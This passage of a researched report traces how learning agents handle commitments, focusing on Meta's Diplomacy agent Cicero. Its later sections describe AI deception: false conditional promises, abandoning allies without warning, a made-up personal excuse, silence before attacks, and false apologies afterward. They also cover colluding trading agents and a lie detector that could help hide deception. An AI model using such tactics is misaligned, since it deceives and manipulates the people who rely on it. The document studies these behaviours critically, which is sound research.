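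A fine that the environment collects is easier to rely on than a sanction that another player must carry out. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Get It in Writing* (2022) that if agents can sign a rich enough range of enforced contracts, and each can observe the whole state of the game, every equilibrium that stays rational at each step maximizes the group's total reward. This result doesn't help in Diplomacy, because the players' total is fixed.

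### Agents that choose whether to promise

The closest later test of how punishment affects learning agents is Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), which trained four identical simulated countries over 70 policy years. Each year a country proposes commitments to the others, accepts or rejects theirs, and then decides how much to cut its emissions. It pays for its own cuts, but all four countries share the benefit. The commitments cover methane, at a level of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a country that falls short of its highest accepted commitment pays a fixed penalty. Unlike the Diplomacy agents, these agents learned all three decisions from reward.

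The table gives the range over three training runs. Rewards are negative because they measure costs, so a figure closer to zero is better. They exclude the penalties. A fixed policy of equal effort by all four countries scores −87.12.

| Penalty | Group reward | Commitments broken | Average level accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
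| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | none | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | none | 0 to 0.32 |

Without a penalty for breaking promises, the countries could promise anything, and they cut too little. A low penalty made most of them keep their promises, and a medium one made all of them do so. They also broke no promises under a high penalty, but largely because they promised little. Hughes and colleagues had to force their agents to sign contracts because they feared this outcome.

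The Diplomacy experiment could not have revealed such a retreat, because its agents chose contracts by a fixed procedure that ignored the risk of sanctions. Its figure of 99.8 per cent of contracts kept therefore does not show how many contracts a warier agent would have refused. It is uncertain how far the climate result carries over, since it rests on three runs with four identical players, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

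### Who pays for the sanctions

In the example of the sanctioning agent, the agent lost two points and the deviator lost eight, and those ten points went to the other five players, who had done nothing. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe this as the second-order free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from a society in which people punish cheats, but the punisher gains nothing by doing it, so each player would rather leave it to someone else.

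Kramár and colleagues studied what happens when sanctioning agents can break contracts, or stop punishing when it hurts their own position too much. They found that a population of sanctioning agents is only near an equilibrium, because a member gains slightly by breaking the odd contract late in the game. Once breaches become common, punishing them puts the punisher at a serious disadvantage. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperation can be fully stable. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, their summary of the work, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn that the incentives to break contracts and stop punishing can gradually erode cooperation. They suggest repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system as possible remedies.

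Sanctions can also fail less visibly, because agents that keep learning could lose their readiness to punish. As long as everyone keeps their contracts, a sanctioning agent plays identically to an ordinary negotiator and wins equally often, so a reward based only on outcomes does not preserve that readiness. The loss would not lower the agents' win rate until another agent broke a contract.

Evidence on the remedies is mixed. Dasgupta and Musolesi trained populations of agents that could punish their own partners (direct punishment), punish agents who had cheated others (third-party punishment), choose partners and see reputations. Direct punishment promoted cooperation, and worked better alongside reputation and partner choice. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but populations that used direct punishment earned more. Diplomacy's sanctioning agents retaliate only for contracts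 broken with themselves, so nobody has yet shown how agents in that game would treat a traitor, or one another, if every player were a third-party punisher. Reputation alone may do little, since independent learners in an earlier study that Dasgupta and Musolesi discuss failed to cooperate even with a central record of everyone's conduct.

Language models, programs trained mainly to predict text, have had similar problems. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), models that negotiated repeatedly with the same parties identified a hidden adversary within a few games, but without guidance on using that knowledge they did not get significantly better results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that letting models pay to punish one another did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, although the same option makes people contribute considerably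 more to a common pot.

Agents can nonetheless learn to punish without being given retaliation as a goal. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studied trading agents that had learned to collude, keeping their profits above the competitive level at the expense of everyone else in the market. When one agent deviated from this pattern, the others' response cost it at least as much as it had gained. Deviations followed by extra selling became more frequent early in training, peaked, and then declined, which is consistent with the agents learning to punish and then rarely needing to.

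## 2022: Cicero, an agent built to say only what it planned to do

The contracts in DeepMind's experiments were formal, so a program could check whether an agent had kept one. People playing ordinary Diplomacy bargain in conversation. In November 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented Cicero as the first agent to play the full game at a human level. Cicero combines a planner, which chooses orders, with a language model, which writes messages about those orders. The researchers used reinforcement learning only for the planner and trained the language model to imitate people.

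### From the board to a plan

Cicero begins each round of planning by predicting every player's orders with a network that imitates people. The network's input includes the board, recent orders and the messages Cicero has sent and received, so a promise from Italy changes the orders it predicts Italy will give.

On its own, this network is easy to manipulate. In one test position, it gave a probability of about 94 per cent to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now gave 85 per cent to Belgium. People mostly write such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned to predict the move from the thanks, even when there was no agreement.

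Cicero therefore uses the network only as the anchor policy for piKL, the search that weighs a player's expected score against closeness to human play. In another position, England offered to leave the English Channel if Cicero, playing France, moved its units out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejected the withdrawal because it would have left France too exposed.

The search runs separately for each of the other six players because their conversations with Cicero are private. If Cicero and Austria have secretly agreed to attack Italy, the forecast for Italy must not assume that Italy knows. Cicero then combines the six forecasts and chooses the set of orders $a$ that maximises

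$$u(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a),\qquad \lambda=0.003,$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected final score and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitating network gives to those orders after reading Cicero's conversations.

The expected score comes from a value function that the researchers trained, as with Diplodocus, by self-play with a fixed anchor policy and sum-of-squares scoring. The training games contained no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computing time, so the reward did not favour honesty or dishonesty. Self-play training did make the planner stronger. Against six agents that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0 per cent with this value function and 25.8 per cent with one learned only from human games.

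### Teaching a language model to follow a plan

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. It learned first from internet text, then from 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy, which contained 12.9 million messages. A model that only imitated those messages would also imitate the lies in them. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore attached an intent to each message, a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. The model learned which messages go with which orders, so during a game it writes messages to fit the orders the planner supplies.

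The records of human games contain messages and final orders, but not what players intended when they wrote the messages. Using the final orders as the intent would have taught the model to lie. For example, if Germany offers to support France into Belgium and then attacks Burgundy, a model trained on that message and order would learn to offer support when it plans to attack.

The researchers avoided this with a separate intent model, which infers a player's likely orders from the conversation. They trained it only on turns in which the players seemed truthful. To find these, they used a language model to estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores. No person checked those turns for lies, and the method would probably miss a lie that the victim had no reason to complain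 about.

The intent model then labelled each message as if the conversation had ended there. To make an agreement look settled, the researchers added an invented line from each player saying that they had entered the orders. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred orders included the right ones 97 per cent of the time. That was up from 93 per cent before the researchers removed the suspected lies, a difference of about eight messages.

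Two expert players from the research team then rated messages that three versions of the language model had written for 126 positions, without knowing which version had written each message.

| Input to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably good message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

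Even when the model was given an intent, about one in fourteen of its unfiltered messages did not fit the plan. The experts had chosen positions they found interesting, so the rate in ordinary positions may have been lower.

### From the plan to a message

When Cicero writes to a player, its own half of the intent is the orders it plans to give that turn. For the recipient's half, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most from those that the recipient is reasonably likely to give and that a person might plausibly propose. As a result, it often suggests something useful to both sides. In a test game, Cicero as France and one of the researchers as Turkey were competing for Tunis. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Rome instead and listed the fleet moves that would get it there, and Turkey gave way.

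Cicero can tell different players different things even when its messages match its plan. In one of the researchers' examples, Cicero plays England and plans to convoy an army to Norway while moving a fleet into the Barents Sea, which threatens Russia. It tells Germany about both moves, but asks Russia only whether an English army in Norway would be a problem. The researchers also gave the model a different plan, in which England takes Norway and helps France into Belgium without threatening Russia. Its message to Russia was the same, word for word, so Russia cannot tell from the message which plan it faces.

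### The filters

The language model's messages sometimes do not follow its intent or are nonsense, so Cicero generates several candidates and discards the bad ones. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, screen for nonsense. In live games they rejected 53 per cent of the candidates. Some errors still get through. In an example from Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), Cicero, playing Austria, asks Italy to move to Venice and later objects to the same move.

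The intent filter is the main check on honesty. It estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the candidate message, and rejects the message if it lowers that probability by more than a small amount. If Cicero plans to enter the Barents Sea, a promise to stay out lowers the estimated probability of that move, so the filter should reject the promise. A message that never mentions the Barents Sea barely changes the probability, so it passes.

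The researchers set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65 per cent) but also removed about 238 of the other messages (24 per cent), so only about one in twenty rejected messages was a real contradiction. Seven contradictions remained among some 762 messages, which lowered the rate from 2.0 to 0.9 per cent. At that rate, Cicero would have sent roughly one contradictory message per game, since it sent about 130 messages in each. This estimate is rough because the test messages came from an early version of Cicero. With only 20 contradictions in the sample, the true detection rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent. In live play the filter rejected 18.8 per cent of messages.

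The value filter is meant to remove messages that would weaken Cicero's position. For each of eight candidate messages, it predicts how the recipient would respond and estimates the expected score of Cicero's planned orders against that response. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, the filter discards the worst three and Cicero chooses at random from the rest. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15 per cent of the time. In a test on 127 scenarios, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62 per cent of the time.

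The value filter lets Cicero withhold a plan when revealing it would lower its expected score. Suppose that four of the eight candidate messages reveal a planned move to the Barents Sea, and that Russia would then block the move, lowering Cicero's expected score by 0.01. The filter removes three of the four, so the chance of revealing the plan falls from 50 to 20 per cent. But a false promise to stay out of the Barents Sea could raise Cicero's expected score, because Russia might leave the sea unguarded. The value filter would tend to keep that lie, and only the intent and the intent filter would make Cicero less likely to send it.

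### Honest speech and kept promises

Cicero was honest in the sense that its messages had to match the orders it planned when it wrote them, but it could change those orders later. It recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan. Cicero could therefore betray another player without lying. For example, it might offer France support into Belgium while planning to give it, receive a better offer from England two minutes later, and attack France.

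In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might not follow through because its plans could change, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, added that it had "lied" only by accident. Others have since applied different tests. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compares players' messages with their later moves, and *AI Deception* (2023) examines whether Cicero honoured its commitments.

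A promise had a small effect on Cicero's orders, through the term $\lambda\log\tau(a)$. In a hypothetical case, before a promise, the imitating network gives loyal orders a probability of 50 per cent and an attack on the ally 5 per cent. Cicero attacks if that raises its expected score by more than $0.003\times\ln 10\approx0.007$. After the promise, the network gives loyal orders 90 per cent and the attack 1 per cent, and the threshold rises to $0.003\times\ln 90\approx0.0135$. An average player scores 0.143, so the promise deters Cicero only from attacks that would gain it very little.

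The value function adds no further penalty for breaking a promise. Its inputs are the board and recent orders, not messages, so it gives the same value to the position after an attack whether or not Cicero had promised peace. It can still reflect the usual drawbacks of attacking a neighbour, because the self-play games stayed close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. A person who has just been deceived may refuse to cooperate for years of game time, and Cicero's planning did not account for this.

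Cicero's promises about later turns are even less closely tied to its plans. The intent includes orders up to the next movement turn, but the planner chooses only those for the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the rest. If Cicero offers to help Italy next spring, the offer reflects what people tend to discuss in such positions, and Cicero plans from scratch when spring comes.

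Time pressure weakened the link between Cicero's messages and its plans a little further. Negotiation periods lasted five minutes, and a message could take 10 to 30 seconds to generate, so the researchers ran Cicero's conversation with each player on a separate machine and updated its orders on another. A new message from France did not interrupt a message Cicero was writing to Germany, so Germany could receive a statement based on a plan Cicero had just abandoned.

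Intents also cover only orders. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team did not condition messages on long-term cooperation or on gossip about other players, so it could not control what Cicero said on either subject. The language model also invented details about its personal life and earlier games, which are common subjects in human conversations. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", to reduce this.

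### Why the designers wanted honesty

Meta built Cicero this way partly for strategic reasons. Its team argued on Reddit that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. Goff told Vice, in *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that Cicero performed better when it did not lie, even if it told a player that it was about to attack them. He does the same in his own games, so that people believe him when he says he won't attack.

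The researchers also had technical reasons for basing messages on the real plan. Such messages help players coordinate, and according to another answer from MetaAI_Official, using intents meant the language model didn't have to do most of the work of learning strategy and legal moves. The researchers also had ethical concerns. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that similar technology could manipulate people outside the game, and Brown called AI systems capable of deception "a dicey issue".

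The published experiments do not test whether honesty improved Cicero's results. The closest comparison used a version of Cicero without the intents or filters. Against six agents that imitated people, this version scored 35.5 per cent and the full Cicero 32.0. Against six copies of Cicero, it scored 14.5 per cent, close to an equal share among seven players (14.3). But these opponents are poorly suited to testing the value of honesty. The imitators had learned that friendly players send many messages, and they cooperated with whoever wrote to them most. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its score against them rose to 50.4 per cent. People might have punished inconsistent messages that the imitators ignored.

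Goff also told Vice that Cicero learned for itself that lies are a poor strategy and that it should not volunteer information. The design doesn't support this, because Cicero's self-play contained no messages and so could not teach it which statements worked best. The researchers made it honest by removing suspected lies from the intent model's training data and by conditioning messages on real plans. The value filter also removed some messages that revealed too much, although the model may have learned some reticence from human players, who seldom announce their attacks.

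### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, sending 5,277 messages and facing 82 different opponents. Games ended after the game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring, in which the seven players' scores add up to 100 per cent. Cicero's mean score was 25.8 per cent, which left its opponents with a mean of 12.4 per cent.

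Cicero ranked tenth of the 83 players by average score, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. Among the 46 who had played more than one game, it came fourth, in the top 10 per cent. Among the 19 who had played at least five, it came second. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, although players were ranked on their best three games, which favoured those who played more often.

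During the league, the researchers did not tell the players that one of them was a program. In an earlier experiment without messages, some people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Nobody appears to have identified Cicero during a game, though one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat afterwards. The researchers told everyone at the end and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

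Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether the conversations improved cooperation by comparing the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before any messages that turn. They also computed the orders that Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have given in the same positions. The table shows averages per game.

| Source of the orders | Support orders for other powers | Effective supports, given or received | Supports that matched the partner's move, given or received |
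|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after talking | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero, before talking | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Talking with its partners helped Cicero coordinate its orders with theirs, though people still coordinated better with one another. This coordination may have added little to Cicero's score, since USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that later researchers restricted its messages and found no significant change.

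## 2022 to 2026: did Cicero betray its allies?

Cicero could change its planned orders a minute after making a promise, and its opponents saw only the promise and then the attack. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and three co-authors argue in *AI Deception* that Cicero did worse than change its plans. They read transcripts released by Meta and call Cicero "an expert liar". *AI Deception* first appeared in 2023, and the journal *Patterns* published it in May 2024.

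Park and his co-authors consider a commitment honest only if the speaker means it when making it and keeps it afterwards. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some goal other than telling the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or wishes of its own.

Cicero could break its word for several reasons. It might have been planning the attack when it made the promise. It might have planned to keep the promise and then found better orders. Or its language model might have written a promise unconnected to any plan.

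### Four exchanges

In the most serious case, from a league game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and his co-authors argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray it.

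The order of the messages is strong evidence, but it doesn't settle what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Cicero recalculated its orders with every message, so it could have switched from siding with Germany to siding with England and back, with each message matching its current plan. But it would be quite a coincidence if those switches left England exposed at the right time.

More likely, the safeguards failed to catch the promise. The intent filter only compares a message with the orders Cicero is planning, and this message said what Cicero would do *if* someone invaded. The value filter would probably have favoured the promise because it reassured a player who was about to be attacked. No part of Cicero plans a series of messages, so it probably did not devise the scheme as a person would. England still came to believe something false that helped its attackers, which makes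 this a betrayal whatever Cicero was planning. *AI Deception* gives only the messages, not the orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England, which would be needed to tell whether the promise was also a planned lie.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep their units out of a shared zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan is enough to explain this, since Cicero's promises about later turns had little effect on its orders. But a person who changes plans can warn their partner, and Cicero had no rule requiring it to do so. England had no chance to rearrange its defences.

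Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and his co-authors write that its repeated deception helped, but one game can't show that. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and her co-authors ran 180 games, each between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The most useful kind of communication added about 0.2 of a supply centre compared with random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. People may respond to messages more than copies of Cicero do, but the advantage of playing France could explain a win without any lying.

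In another exchange, Cicero, playing Austria, agreed with the person playing Russia that neither would attack, then attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria, which would make the attack preemptive. But the answer is poor evidence of Cicero's reasons. Its intents contained only orders, so the language model had to supply a reason from what people usually say after a stab. Elsewhere, Park et al.'s *AI Deception* discusses "unfaithful reasoning", in which an AI system explains its output with something other than the real cause, and Cicero's answer may be a case of it. Cicero forecast its neighbours' moves, so its logged forecast for Russia would show whether it expected a stab.

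The last exchange came after Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This false claim had nothing to do with orders, so the intent filter had nothing to check. The model was writing what a person might write after an absence, as it did when it invented other details of its life. Park and his co-authors suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That is possible, though a language model error is enough to explain the message.

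### The developers' answer

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, answered part of the charge in 2022, before Park and his co-authors made it. He wrote that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched the actions it currently planned, but that it sometimes changed its plans. *AI Deception* quotes the first part of this statement as a claim that the transcripts refute. In the full statement, Lewis claimed that Cicero planned to keep its promises when it made them, but conceded that it did not always keep them. The broken agreements with England and Russia are compatible with his account, but the North Sea promise is hard to reconcile with it.

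Adam Lerer, another developer, wrote that the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at working out how much a particular lie would reduce another player's willingness to cooperate later. A planner that cannot estimate this effect for lies cannot estimate it for broken promises either, but the developers restricted only lies, which left the gap seen in the transcripts.

Always keeping commitments is a demanding standard for a Diplomacy player. People break agreements too, so the charge of betrayal needs a comparison between Cicero and human players. Park and his co-authors looked for examples of deception and did not report how often it happened. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, which restates their findings for general readers, calls Cicero "a master of deception". Jonathan May, who helped run the 2024 study, disagreed, telling USC Viterbi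 that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

### Counting broken promises

May, Wongkamjan and their colleagues paid players recruited from Diplomacy forums to play 24 fast games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew they would face a program. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned orders. They also labelled every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and marked any message they received that they suspected was a lie.

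Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally strong. Cicero was a strong player, though less dominant than the 20 wins suggest.

To find broken promises, the researchers trained a program to turn messages into a formal description of the moves the sender says they will make. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a promise. If the sender's final orders don't include the promised move, the program records a broken commitment. For example, if Germany agrees to move to Sweden, it breaks that commitment by attacking England in Norway, and also by going to Denmark to hold off France without telling England. The method therefore counts changes of plan as well as lies, which suits the question of whether Cicero's allies could rely on it.

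| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Another copy of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person | Another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to one another. But the measure is a share of all messages, not of promises, and each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, compared with about 107 for each person. Each Cicero had about 1.3 detected breaches per game and each person about 1.4. Neither rate measures the share of promises kept. If Cicero's extra messages contained extra promises, it kept a larger share than people did, but if they were mostly chat, its advantage nearly disappears.

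The detector also makes many mistakes. In a check of about 4,800 messages, 51 per cent of those it flagged really were broken commitments (its precision), and it caught 71 per cent of all broken commitments (its recall). At those rates, about 27 of the 53 flags on Cicero's messages to people would be real, and the true total, including those the detector missed, would be about 38. The same correction reduces the 35 flags on messages between people to about 25 broken commitments. The ranking holds if the detector is equally error-prone for both kinds of sender, but its error rates may differ because people and Cicero write differently.

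The detector's omissions matter more. It compares single moves and looks back only to the previous message, so it misses promises made over a long conversation. It also doesn't detect broken alliances. In one of the games, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the person playing Italy, who accepted and then deceived it. The detector recorded nothing, because neither player had promised a particular move. It would probably have missed all four exchanges that Park and his co-authors criticise. The agreements with England and Russia were promises to stay away, the North Sea promise depended on someone else's attack, and the phone call was not about the game.

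A low rate of broken promises can also hide a damaging betrayal. The Learned Deviator, which Kramár and colleagues built to wait for the right moment to break a contract, kept more than 99 per cent of its contracts but still broke one when it mattered. The 24-game study counts all broken promises equally, although a single attack on an ally with an undefended border can decide a game and a missed support order may make no difference.

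### What the players suspected

People suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to them were lies (1,005 messages), compared with 7.1 per cent of one another's (162 messages), even though Cicero broke fewer detected commitments than they did.

Players were poor at spotting lies from other people. They suspected 162 human messages, but the senders had labelled only five of those as lies. Senders admitted to 45 lies to other people in total, so recipients caught one in nine. About 2 per cent of all messages between people were lies, compared with about 3 per cent of the suspected ones, so players did barely better than chance. The same check was not possible for suspicions of Cicero, because it did not label its own messages.

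The players may have noticed something the detector missed. An ally that agrees to a lasting peace and attacks two turns later seems dishonest, even if every message about its current orders was accurate. But some of the players' suspicion may be distrust of programs, since they knew programs were in the game and could usually tell which players they were. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, they scored 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end.

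People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They admitted to 273 lies to Cicero, or 5.3 per cent of their messages to it, compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to other people. The study reports 3.7 and 0.6 per cent because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent, and they sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to other people. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. The players were largely right, because its value function ignored messages. In the break-even formula for betrayal, that expectation means a lower estimated probability of punishment, which makes lying more attractive.

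Cicero also wasn't especially good at persuading people. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if they gave an order that another player had suggested and that they had not already planned. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 per cent. An expert liar would presumably do better, although this measure doesn't count messages that persuade an ally to keep to an existing plan, such as leaving a border unguarded.

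### Silence before an attack, an excuse afterwards

Cicero could also mislead an ally by sending nothing. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player on Cicero's team, told Dharna and colleagues in 2026 that Cicero often stopped writing to a player when it planned to stab them or do something they would resent. He said the language model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the filter that checks whether a message is strategically useful rejected all of them. Cicero sometimes also stopped answering an ally who had turned down its favourite plan and suggested a worse one.

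The published design does not fully explain this, because the value filter never discards more than three of the eight candidate messages. Other filters probably removed the rest. Once false reassurances and honest messages that would weaken its position are filtered out, Cicero may have little left to say in a turn when it is about to attack.

Silence can be a sign of a coming attack. As an invented example, suppose that Cicero attacks a certain neighbour in 20 turns out of 100 and goes silent before 16 of those attacks, but also goes silent in 16 of the 80 peaceful turns. The chance of an attack when Cicero is silent is then one half, compared with one fifth overall. Only someone who had played Cicero many times could learn this pattern, and its league opponents did not know that they were facing a program.

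In the next round of talks, Cicero would quite often begin by apologising, saying that it had not seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra reports that this worked surprisingly well if Cicero used it only once with each player. The victim often excused the attack as a mistake and went on cooperating, while Cicero kept the better position it had gained from the attack.

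The intent filter looks at planned orders, so it was not designed to catch the apology, which is a false statement about the past. Zijlstra thinks the apology came from the training data, because people often say something like this after a silence. That would make it an imitated excuse rather than a scheme Cicero worked out. It is still better evidence for the charge in *AI Deception* than the phone call, because it recurred, it concerned the betrayal itself, and it helped Cicero keep an ally it had just attacked. Zijlstra's account is a recollection and gives no counts, so it is unknown how often this happened.

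Cicero's silences came from filters that the developers wrote, and its excuses came from a model trained to imitate people. This design suggests that Cicero did not learn the silences through reinforcement learning, although Dharna and colleagues present them that way. Self-play training influenced both the silences and the excuses indirectly, by determining which attacks Cicero planned and how much the value filter estimated a message would hurt Cicero's position.

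### Using Cicero's value function to catch liars

Cicero's value function can estimate what a broken promise would cost the person who believed it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, use it to flag proposals that sound too good to be true. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to give the orders $\hat a_i$ and promises to give $\hat a_j$ in return. Let $a_i$ be what $i$ would otherwise do and $a_j$ the orders $j$ might really be planning. With $u_i$ and $u_j$ for the two players' expected scores, the method calculates three numbers:

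$$\text{bait}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$
$$\text{switch}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$
$$\text{edge}=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

The bait is what the victim would gain by accepting if the promise were kept. The switch is what the victim would lose if they accepted and were then betrayed. The edge is what the betrayer gains from the victim's cooperation.

In an invented example, Austria asks Italy for help against Turkey. Italy's expected score is 0.20 if it helps and Austria keeps its promise, 0.11 if it helps and Austria attacks Italy, and 0.17 if it sticks to its own plan. If Austria attacks, Austria's expected score is 0.24 when Italy's armies have left to help and 0.16 when they have stayed home. The bait is the 0.03 Italy gains by helping if Austria keeps its promise, the switch is the 0.09 Italy loses if Austria breaks that promise, and the edge is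 the 0.08 Austria gains from Italy's armies being away when it attacks.

An honest offer can produce the same numbers, because anyone who relies on an ally gives that ally a chance to attack. A small neural network therefore combines the three numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers trained it on messages from twelve games in which human players had labelled their own lies, and tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, 80 of which were lies.

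| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Value function and wording | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Language model judging the message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Language model comparing the message with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network trained on the same games | 0.263 | 0.171 |

The first method flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. The one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, which Germany kept even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it. The method missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal. Manually correcting its reading of the other 20 raised recall only to 0.300.

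The language model, which did the same task without the value function, labelled 45.5 per cent of the messages as lies. It tended to treat any difference between a message and the orders Cicero predicted as a sign of deception, although a player usually has several reasonable orders to choose from. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, so the comparison gives little evidence of what larger language models could detect.

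Wongkamjan and colleagues then applied their method to a collection of 40,000 games from Meta that includes messages from people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4 per cent of the messages they sampled. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and confirmed 72.7 per cent of them as deceptive. These figures help assess the detector but don't measure Cicero's honesty, because they don't separate Cicero's messages from people's. The reviewers also couldn't tell a lie from a change of plan. The method's designers want it to warn players during live games, but nobody has yet used it that way.

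An agent could also use the same calculations to choose its lies by expected gain, searching for proposals with a large edge and an attractive bait. Cicero never did this, since its proposals had to fit orders it was planning. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help future systems hide deception better.

### How far honest speech reached

Cicero's honesty rules probably reduced one kind of betrayal, false promises about particular orders in the current turn. The best evidence for this, the rate of 0.76 per cent, is indirect. No published experiment has compared how often Cicero breaks its promises with and without its intents and filters in games against people. The comparison with human players does not separate the effect of the rules from the effects of Cicero's playing style and the number of messages it sends.

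Cicero's honesty rules had little effect on whether it attacked, because a promise barely affected which orders the planner chose. An agent with the same planner and no honesty rules might have chosen many of the same attacks, but lied about them beforehand where Cicero said nothing. A neighbour that left its border undefended might have fared similarly against either agent.

Two additions to Cicero could test how much of its league score depended on being able to change plans without telling its partners. One would lower the planner's expected score for every order that breaks a recent promise, as a stronger version of the term that already ties Cicero to human play. The other would require Cicero to tell a partner when it drops an agreement, giving the partner time to defend itself. Either would probably lower Cicero's score against people who expect no such warning, and the size of the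 drop would measure that dependence.

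## 2020 to 2026: reinforcement learning in military simulators

The agents that military researchers train in simulators have a single enemy and are at war with it from the first move, whereas a Diplomacy player who attacks one neighbour must still deal with five other players. Researchers often publish these agents' rewards term by term, which makes it easier than in StarCraft or Diplomacy to trace an aggressive or cautious style to its source.

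### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the final of a contest between eight teams' programs, each flying a simulated F-16 fighter at close range against another. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone extending from the attacker's nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

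$$\frac{3000-d}{2500},$$

so a shot from 1,000 feet did four times as much damage as one from 2,500. An aircraft won when its opponent ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw. Because the rules required one side's destruction, the agents could choose only how to bring it about.

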